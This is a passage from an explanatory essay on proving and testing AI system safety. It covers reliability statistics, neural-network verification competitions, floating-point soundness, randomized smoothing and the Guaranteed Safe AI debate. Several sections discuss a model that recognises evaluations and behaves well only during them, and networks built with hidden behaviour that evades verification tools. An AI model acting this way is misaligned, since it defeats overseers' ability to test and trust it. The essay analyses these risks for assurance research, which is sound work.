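| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times | 69 million |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4.75 times | 144 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that proof could supply part of the initial confidence, because engineers can verify simple safety subsystems in the conventional way even if the main driving software learned its behaviour from data. The required mileage depends heavily on that confidence, and more than doubles if the confidence falls from 90% to 80%. At 95% the company would need no road tests, but its case would then rest entirely on its initial beliefs.

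The method also doesn't make extremely low rates easy to demonstrate. Suppose an engineer wants to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and is 90% confident that the true rate is a hundred times lower. She still needs about 750 million hours without a failure, or 86,000 years for one machine. This is a quarter of the classical amount, which is useful for a large fleet but not for a prototype. Zhao and colleagues also show that no amount of failure-free testing supports a claim below the target ε, because the engineer's stated beliefs give no reason to expect a lower rate.

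*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. Suppose the assessor believes a good monitor could have almost no chance of one kind of failure. A single failure of that kind then reduces her worst-case confidence to zero, and no finite run of successes can restore it.

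An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred gets a finite answer, which looks better only because she has less information. Being cautious about the number of failures therefore does not make up for leaving out what kind they were. An assessor can legitimately avoid the collapse if she has evidence that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each way. A related paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure, which may be closer to what its users want to know.

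All these results assume that trials are independent, or nearly so, and real trials often aren't. A second mile on the same quiet motorway adds little evidence to the first. If a test set contains ten near-copies of every situation, 3,000 clean trials count as only about 300, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to this case and finds that a few failures can allow confidence to rise higher in the long run than no failures would. A plausible reason is that isolated failures, unlike an unbroken run of successes, are evidence that the trials are not all repeating one another.

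### Changed conditions, attackers and recognised tests

Self-driving cars move to new cities and receive new software, so an assessor often has the driving record of a slightly different system from the one she is assessing. Suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality, which is enough to support a safety claim there, and the company wants to make the same claim in city B. Zhao and colleagues find that if the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, the car needs no more driving. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles in B. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in A.

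This happens because her confidence in the car's design applied to city A. In the worst case, her 20% doubt about B is all doubt that the car is almost perfect in A but just misses the limit in B. Clean miles in A, however many, don't make that possibility less likely. The same calculation applies when B is a software update instead of a city, so an AI system that changes often may never build up a long record for any one version.

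An attacker can change the odds. In the radio example, noise sends the transmitter to Reconnect on 9% of attempts, and the link loses a command 1.6% of the time. If someone jams the link so that every attempt leads to Reconnect, then x = y and y = 0.05 + 0.95x, so x = 1. The link eventually loses every command, because each reconnection carries a 5% risk of losing it and the jammer can keep forcing reconnections until that happens.

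A sound proof has to treat anything an attacker can influence as the attacker's choice and hold for the worst choice. Markov decision processes can represent this because they combine random moves with choices. Deciding what the attacker can influence is harder, and the model doesn't determine it. Random bit flips in memory occur at a measurable rate, but an attacker can also cause bit flips with Rowhammer. AMD likewise warned that the RDSEED fault could let a local attacker influence the numbers the instruction returned.

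Tests are much less useful if the system being tested can recognise them. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and used full pollution controls only during those tests. The tests measured emissions accurately, but the cars polluted more on the road. An AI model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use raises the same problem, even if nobody designed it to behave differently during evaluations.

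The effect on the zero-failure bound is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model fails with probability p in real use, but recognises a share s of its tests and always behaves well in those. Its chance of failing a randomly chosen test is (1 − s)p, so n clean tests support only

p < 3/(n(1 − s))

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them as tests, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, there is no bound. A clean record is compatible with any value of s, the share of tests the model recognises, so evidence about s has to come from elsewhere, such as comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in closely monitored real use.

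## Learned components

A proof about an AI model covers every input, so it would hold even if the model could tell when it was being tested. Most learned components are neural networks, which in one respect suit proof better than transistors do, because a trained network is a fixed list of numbers, called parameters, with fixed rules for combining them. Anyone who has the file has an exact description of the function and does not need to measure anything. The first difficulty is the requirement to be proved.

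### Substitutes for a missing specification

Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. The module receives an image as thousands of numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the lists of numbers that show a person. If someone did, the car could use the formula instead of a learned module. A module that screens chatbot requests for "harmful" ones has the same problem. Seshia and colleagues think such specifications are hard to write, and perhaps impossible where the task amounts to a version of the Turing test.

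Verification researchers usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one image x* and require the network to give the same label to every image x that satisfies

|xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where xᵢ is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these numbers, each at one of 256 levels. If ε is a single level, up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images lie within range, and the proof covers them all.

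This is still a small neighbourhood. Moving the photograph one pixel to the left usually changes many of its pixel values by more than one level, so the proof does not cover the shifted photograph or a second photograph of the same person. Local robustness also does not require the label to be right, so a network that labels every image a pedestrian meets the definition for every image.

Researchers have looked for more meaningful substitutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test problems in an annual contest between verification tools. In one problem, the tools check whether a network still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves or turns. This is a real physical change, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and the turns as small as a four-thousandth of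 a degree.

Another problem, safeNLP, concerns chatbots that receive medical questions or have to disclose that they are not human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest box containing all the resulting points. A tool tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A wording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

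Some learned components have natural specifications. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their inputs are five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write requirements as inequalities. A network that estimates how many records a database query will return should give a larger output for a larger input, a requirement that is also easy to write down.

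For the car, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead of the module. The requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object" does not mention pedestrians, but proving that the car meets it requires a model of the road and the car's sensors. They also point out that if a component keeps learning after it is verified, engineers have to allow for future changes or verify it again.

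### Exact verification of ReLU networks

Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off (giving 0) or on (passing the sum through). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to linear equations that a tool can solve easily, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether any input violates a requirement of this kind is NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem without taking exponentially long in the worst case. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a OR (NOT b) OR c", and let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1. For this clause, the network computes

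ReLU(b − a − c)

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each clause's term equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable x, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all these terms. It reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving that the output is always positive therefore means proving that no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. VNN-COMP tests verification tools on networks built in a similar way, because the designer knows the right answers in advance.

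NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and useful networks are often easier to verify. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allow up to about 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. The earliest attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the winning tool settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

### Enclosures for a network

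Tools avoid going through the patterns one by one by computing enclosures. The cheapest enclosure is an interval for each quantity, but intervals ignore how quantities are related, as they did for the two voltages that shared a manufacturing parameter. If x lies in [0, 1], subtracting intervals gives

x − x ∈ [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]

although x − x is always 0.

The same thing happens in a network with only two neurons. Let the input x lie in [−1, 1], and let

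h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the absolute value of x, so it lies in [0, 1]. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic puts h₁ and h₂ each in [0, 1] and therefore y in [0, 2], so it cannot prove the requirement, even though y meets it.

A better enclosure expresses its bounds in terms of x. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, and when the tool adds these bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement. Branch and bound instead splits the range of x. When x is in [0, 1], h₂ is always off, and when x is in [−1, 0], h₁ is always off, so y is in [0, 1] in both cases. The best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run both on GPUs.

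Approximating ReLU with straight lines also loses precision. At z = 0, the line is at 0.5 while ReLU is 0, and later layers can magnify the excess. If each layer made the enclosure 1.5 times too wide, 20 layers would make it more than 3,000 times too wide. Splitting recovers the lost precision, but a tool that has to split on 50 neurons may have to check 2⁵⁰ cases, so the work again grows exponentially.

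### What VNN-COMP verifies

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 1,182. Some of its results were:

| Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
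| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Recognising 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The difficulty of verification depends on how many inputs can vary, as well as on the number of parameters. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs can vary, so a tool can split the input range into small pieces. This is harder for a photograph, which has thousands of numbers that can vary at once.

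Engineers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, though this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images. In the table below, "proved" means that the network labelled the image correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved the label stable within ε. Each attempt had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Images and size of change | Correct | Proved | Ran out of time |
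|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network was more accurate, but the tool ran out of time on it more often and so proved less about it. In the tests with changes of eight levels out of 255, which a person would barely notice, the network got more than 40% of the images wrong even before they were changed.

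The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, the same as the previous year's largest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The biggest version of Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, has 405 billion, nearly 3,000 times as many. Language models are transformers, networks in which each part of the input can affect how the network processes the others. The competition's two transformers for classifying images have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut the number of layers to two or three to make verification manageable. Both label about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

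More is possible than the competition shows, because the organisers allow at most about six hours for most sets of questions, on a single rented machine. But more time and computing power would not close a gap this large. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers overstate what it can achieve.

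The tools also make mistakes. One of the 2026 entrants, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions, so when tools give different answers, the organisers require any tool that reports a violation to produce the input that causes it. If every tool wrongly reports a proof, the error may go unnoticed. Vibecheck, the runner-up, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, the remedy McCarthy relied on for ordinary software, and it would then matter much less who or what had written the tool.

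### Floating-point sums and deployed networks

Most of these proofs assume that the network calculates with real numbers. Chips use floating-point numbers, whose sum can depend on the order of the additions, as in the earlier bfloat16 example. A network adds up millions of products in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Some systems compute parts of a sum in parallel and combine them in whatever order they finish, so the order can change between runs.

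A tool's bounds can exclude the result a chip computes, even if the tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Suppose a tool computes 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ from left to right. It never has to round, so its enclosure is the single number 2⁵³ + 2, which is the exact sum. A chip that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately gets 2⁵³, which is outside the enclosure.

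In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verification tool theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed network can produce. To test the difference, they made versions of a handwritten-digit classifier with hidden behaviour that depended on the number format or the order of additions. On the same GPU with the same software, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

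In tests on networks altered to contain hidden behaviour, each of eight verification tools missed that behaviour in at least two networks. But such networks take deliberate effort to build, and one of the two versions that every tool missed behaved normally in all eight computing environments tested. The result matters most to someone who receives a network from a supplier she doesn't trust, because the supplier could give her a valid proof about the network's file even though the network misbehaves on her machines.

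The VNN-COMP organisers have a milder version of this problem. When a tool reports an input that only just violates a requirement, the violation may appear in one program but not in another. Since 2026, the organisers have run every reported input in one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the requirement only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed to have proved the requirement. This makes the scoring reproducible, but it doesn't show whether the violation would occur on other systems.

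Engineers can remove much of the uncertainty by making the computation reproducible. Servers that run a language model usually group requests from different users into batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the software adds numbers. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores for the next word. If two words score 12.001 and 12.000, a change of 0.002 can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text may then differ. To prevent this, engineers can write routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though these routines are usually slower. Ma and colleagues similarly kept the order of calculations constant in their tests of faulty machines.

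Szász and colleagues explain that a tool's bounds become practically sound if it exactly follows the order of operations, precision and rounding used in deployment. If the order can vary, the tool has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, and sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it. They suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic can avoid this problem because it represents numbers as scaled integers, whose sum does not depend on the order as long as the total stays within range.

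### The 2024 exchange about GPUs

In a 2024 online discussion of proposals for AI systems with provable safety guarantees, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that one of the proposed projects would not produce useful bounds, because of nondeterministic GPUs and the variety of floating-point formats.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who supports the proposals, disagreed but declined to bet. He replied that a proof only has to cover everything nondeterministic hardware might do, not predict what it will do. Floating-point formats have precise definitions, so a tool can carry intervals through the calculation and show that the output never enters an unsafe region. He accepted that some processors specify functions such as sine only to within the last digit, but considered this an annoyance rather than an obstacle.

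Another commenter answered that for a real system, such as the largest Llama 3 model in an 8-bit format, the intervals would become too wide to rule anything out. A useful bound would have to assume that rounding errors behave like random noise rather than like errors chosen by an adversary.

If a chip performs 10,000 additions, each with a rounding error between −u and u, the total error can reach 10,000u in the worst case. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, their total has a standard deviation of about 58u. Assuming randomness therefore gives an estimate of the likely error that is more than a hundred times smaller than the worst case, and an analysis of a deep network makes this assumption at every layer.

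The idea that rounding errors cancel out is still an assumption, and it can fail even when nobody is trying to break it. If a chip starts at 256 in bfloat16 and adds 1 a thousand times, the result is still 256, because every addition is rounded in the same direction, back down to 256.

Omohundro conceded that simple intervals can grow too wide and gave x − x as an example. He pointed to methods that track how quantities are related, to branch and bound, and to the prospect that AI theorem provers will find much tighter bounds. The commenter replied that tracking every relationship takes exponential time. He also thought someone who controlled the order of additions in a current system could dangerously influence the model's behaviour. If so, the claim that the model is safe under every order is false, and no theorem prover can prove it.

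Omohundro was right that engineers can describe nondeterministic hardware mathematically. The commenter objected that the resulting bounds would be useless, and the competition results give no reason to think otherwise for language models. Reproducible arithmetic would prevent an attacker from choosing the order of operations, but it would not make the bounds narrow. The commenter noted that even in tiny models, intervals grow very wide mainly because the learned parameters do their task imperfectly, not because of rounding. Omohundro conceded that bounding a transformer's behaviour might not be fruitful, and preferred to have an AI write a simpler program with a proof of its safety.

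### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large for enclosures. An engineer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common label. The procedure as a whole is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most common label with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

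R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number z for which a normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus z standard deviations. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

The formula can be derived from the case of a flat boundary between two labels. If the image is at distance d from the boundary, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p). If an opponent moves the image by less than d, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the original side, so the most common label doesn't change. The theorem behind the method shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network with the same p, however complicated.

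With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. But the engineer has to estimate p by sampling. If she picks a label in advance and the classifier assigns it to all n noisy copies, the zero-failure bound gives p > 1 − 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 1.00 |
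| 10,000,000 | 0.9999997 | 1.25 |

Using a hundred times as many runs increases the radius only from 0.69 to 1.00. A radius of 0.69 allows every number in a photograph with 3,072 numbers to change by about 3 levels out of 255, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 levels. The network has to recognise objects under noise much larger than the changes it is protected against, which usually reduces its accuracy.

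The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It also covers the deployed network more directly than an enclosure does, since the samples come from the real machine. However, the theorem assumes exact noise and exact arithmetic. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of the original network, so a car that processes 30 images a second and uses 1,000 noisy copies of each would need 30,000 runs a second. For a chatbot, a guarantee for small changes does not cover requests that have the same meaning but share hardly any words.

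Some verification tools now offer a similar trade-off. Two of the VNN-COMP 2026 entrants, NNV and n2v, include conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to find a range that a new output will probably fall in. NNV's developers report that the method scales better to large networks than enclosures do, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Compact proofs from mechanistic interpretability

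Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's parameters produce its behaviour. Explaining this can shorten proofs about the network. Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should name the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, proves exactly how often it is right. With forty numbers there would be about 10⁷² sequences, too many to run.

Suppose a researcher finds that the network gives most weight to the largest number in the sequence and copies that number to its output. She can check how much more weight the network gives one number than another for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and check the copying step separately. Then she has to bound the effect of everything her explanation leaves out. The result is a compact proof, which guarantees a minimum accuracy in far fewer steps than running the network on every sequence.

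Most of the difficulty in proving that a network is correct comes from the part of its computation that remains unexplained. Suppose a known mechanism puts the right answer 10 points ahead of any other, and each of four positions adds an unexplained contribution of between −2 and 2 points to that lead. In the worst case the lead shrinks by 8 points, and the right answer still wins. If the contributions range from −3 to 3, the lead could shrink by 12 points and the proof fails, even if the network never makes a mistake. With forty positions, each contribution would have to be smaller than 0.25 points for the proof to work.

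Compact proofs are useful for testing an explanation of a network. If the explanation leaves out half of what the network does, the proof will guarantee only poor accuracy. But a good explanation of a messy network may also give a poor guarantee, because a proof has to allow for the possibility that all the small unexplained effects push in the same direction.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, proposes dropping that worst-case assumption. It would estimate a network's behaviour with heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a structure that links them. Newly found structure can raise or lower the estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid regardless of later discoveries.

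The two-neuron network above is a simple case. If x is spread evenly over [−1, 1], h₁ and h₂ each have an average of 1/4. If they are presumed independent, the average of their product is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But one neuron receives x and the other −x, so one is always off and the product is always 0. Including this fact in the argument corrects the estimate from 1/16 to 0.

Plain sampling is hard to improve on for estimating ordinary averages. After 10,000 runs of the two-neuron network, the estimated average of y has a standard error of about 0.003. A heuristic argument would have to match that accuracy with less computation to be worth using.

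The possible gain is larger for rare failures, because passing every test supports only a modest upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a model fails only when two normally distributed internal quantities both rise more than 4 standard deviations above their averages. Each does so with probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so if they are independent, the model fails with probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁹. An engineer who runs the model 10,000 times will almost certainly see no failures, and can then conclude only that the probability of failure is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

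If the two quantities always rise and fall together, the model fails about 32,000 times as often as estimated under independence. The engineer would still have about a 73% chance of seeing no failures in her 10,000 runs. She could discover the link by comparing the two quantities in those runs, unless it appears only at extreme values. The argument therefore has to derive such links from the parameters, and its estimate may be badly wrong if it omits an important one.

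That risk is greatest when someone has hidden the structure on purpose. Szász and colleagues chose the numbers in their altered networks so that the rounding errors would not cancel like random noise. A heuristic argument that assumed independent rounding errors would have implied that those networks were safe.

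## Proofs about the physical world

A trained network is a known function because its parameters are in a file, but no file specifies a road, a virus or a power grid in the same way. To prove anything about how a system will affect them, an engineer needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and brakes with constant deceleration b. It takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it stops in time if

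d ≥ v²/(2b)

A second proof uses an invariant, a technique that also works for systems whose motion has no simple formula. While the car brakes, d shrinks at a rate of v. So does v²/(2b), because v² shrinks at a rate of 2vb. The difference d − v²/(2b) therefore stays constant. If it is zero or more when braking begins, it is still zero or more when the car stops. At that point v is 0, so the difference equals d, and d cannot be negative.

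A real controller checks the distance only every τ seconds, and the car may accelerate at up to A in the meantime. It can then travel vτ + Aτ²/2 before the brakes come on, and has to stop from a speed of v + Aτ. The safe distance becomes

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(vτ + Aτ²/2)

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s, the delay raises the safe distance from 56 m to 60 m.

Both theorems hold for every positive b, but its value on a given day depends on the tyres, the brakes and the road, and someone has to measure it. Ignoring the delay, a car at 30 m/s needs 56 m to stop if b is 8 m/s², 113 m if it is 4, and 450 m if it is 1. Even a small error in b can cause a collision. If the car's computer uses a b of 8 m/s² and leaves exactly 56.25 m, but the actual value is 7.2, the car is still moving at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) when it reaches the obstacle.

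The engineer can avoid relying on one value of b by proving the car safe for every b of at least 4, but the car must then always leave 113 m. If all the cars in a lane are 5 m long and leave enough room to stop behind a stationary car, about 1,760 can pass each hour with gaps of 56 m, but only about 920 with gaps of 113 m. If she cannot rule out ice, the gap grows to 450 m and the lane is nearly empty.

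### The case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose requiring proofs of safety for almost everything a powerful AI could use to do harm. Their proposal relies on proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they will meet a specification when run, and on hardware that runs only such programs. In one of their examples, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and release it from drones. Under the proposal, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety.

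Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent machine cannot prove a false theorem, and that people can easily check its proofs. The checker for MetaMath, a widely used proof language, has only 300 lines. They also argue that a system without a proof very probably has flaws, which a powerful adversary will find. This second argument is weaker for software in general, because many correct programs have no proof, but it has force for systems under attack, where the attacker needs only one flaw.

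The argument about false theorems is sound, but it protects a physical device only as far as the device matches its description. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the limits such hardware would place on software to laws of physics. The comparison fails for present-day memory, because a program can use Rowhammer to flip bits that, under the machine model, it cannot touch. Omohundro accepts this, and in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of research projects by Goldhaber and him, he suggests that a full solution would need a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetism and materials. Such a model would exclude more attacks, though its parameters would again come from measurements.

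*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a broader framework that divides the work among three components. Its seventeen authors include Russell, Seshia, Wing, Tegmark and Omohundro.

| Component | What it does | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system affects its surroundings | The distance shrinks at a rate of v, and b is between 4 and 8 m/s² |
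| Safety specification | Defines the acceptable outcomes | The car never hits the obstacle |
| Verifier | Provides evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model | The invariant proof, with b = 4 |

The verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible. It can also estimate such a limit, with the estimate becoming accurate as the computer does more work. The estimate may be badly wrong when the computer stops, so it is much weaker than a proved limit.

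Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in the most capable systems, because conditions change and a deceptive system might recognise the tests. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory alongside tests but not in place of them, since bridge designers still have to measure how strong their steel is.

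### Symbols and the world

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both proposals in 2024. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers that concern people are in the physical world. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, carried software that engineers had checked with a formal verification tool called PropCheck. The tool could show that certain bugs in the program would not cause a failure, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that the program would keep running if a transistor in the computer was defective.

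Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If those figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Engineers need bounds wide enough to contain the true value, not an exact prediction. They can use probabilities where they have good evidence for them and ranges where they don't, as in the interval model of the radio link.

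This answers the claim that an imperfect model cannot support a useful guarantee. But the engineer must still show, with empirical evidence, that her enclosure contains the world's behaviour. In Ammann's own example of this difficulty, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and its engineers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as Ammann notes, it had no certified limit on its error, so it could not support a proof about the robot.

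One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is too sweeping in calling it "risible" to expect enclosures that are both sound and tight enough to be useful. The braking theorem with b of at least 4 is a useful enclosure on a dry or wet road. His objection is much more plausible for systems that involve people, as Dickson's other examples show. He is also mistaken that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can check whether the model still fits.

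### Viruses, chatbots and complexity

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson takes this to mean predicting whether an arbitrary sequence could harm people, which he thinks would require simulating a virus in a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, while one of the most advanced simulations of 2022 followed a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

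Part of the answer is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro later explained that he meant a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine then only has to check each order against the list, and a program that does this is simple to verify. The board has to make the biological judgements, including what a customer could make by joining several permitted fragments.

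Ammann proposes a test that would cover new sequences. A virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so a computer could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it through the cell membrane. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human membrane proteins, for example, the computer would have to model 90,000 pairs, each within a tiny patch of membrane. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

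Her test is far more practical than simulating a body, but its soundness depends on biological premises. It would miss a virus whose proteins can open a cell only by acting together, unless the model covered combinations as well as pairs. It would also approve a virus that harmed people by destroying their crops. The test could guarantee that a sequence won't cause infection by a specified route, but not that the sequence is harmless.

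The same problem arises in software, without any biology. A programmer who favours proof-carrying code pointed out, in reply to Omohundro, that he could prove that a program has no buffer overflows or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its ordinary network requests would never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That proof would need a model of every server the program might contact. It is therefore much easier to prove that one well-described system is protected from attack than to prove that a system will harm nothing else.

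Chatbots are even harder to verify. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that an answer will not mislead people when the developer doesn't know who will read it or where they will repeat it. Even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead when taken out of context. Ammann largely agrees, and does not consider her approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

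This concession matters because she also presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound enclosure of human psychology, or what share of valuable work would remain if such systems did only tasks that people could formally verify. Ammann's approach avoids the first problem by keeping people from interacting with the AI directly and letting through only checked outputs. The second question is serious, and nobody in the exchange estimates how much valuable work would be lost.

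### Initial data and the machine in front of us

A perfect model of the body would still need a starting state. Dickson cites a map of a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a complete brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes and still contain errors.

Ammann replies that an enclosure needs only limits on the relevant quantities, not complete data. The braking car supports her point. If its speedometer is accurate to within 0.5 m/s and its distance sensor to within 1 m, the engineer can assume a speed of 30.5 m/s instead of 30 and subtract a metre from the measured distance. With b = 8, this raises the required distance reading from 56 m to about 59 m.

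These proofs work because the errors hardly grow. In a chaotic system, however, small differences in the starting state grow rapidly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately delays this by only about ten seconds, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Ammann therefore excludes systems dominated by chaotic dynamics. She also suggests proving safety for a short period and renewing the proof before it expires, which works if the system has a safe state to return to.

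Dickson also asks how the owner of a machine would know that a proof describes that particular machine. Its maker might have changed a circuit, or the chip might have a defect. Cryptography helps with part of this problem. A digital signature can show that the software is the version someone verified, and special hardware can attest to which program is running. Ammann acknowledges that the owner must then trust that hardware. As Cohn found with VIPER, the final link to the physical chip depends on observation.

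### Can fundamental physics supply the missing premises?

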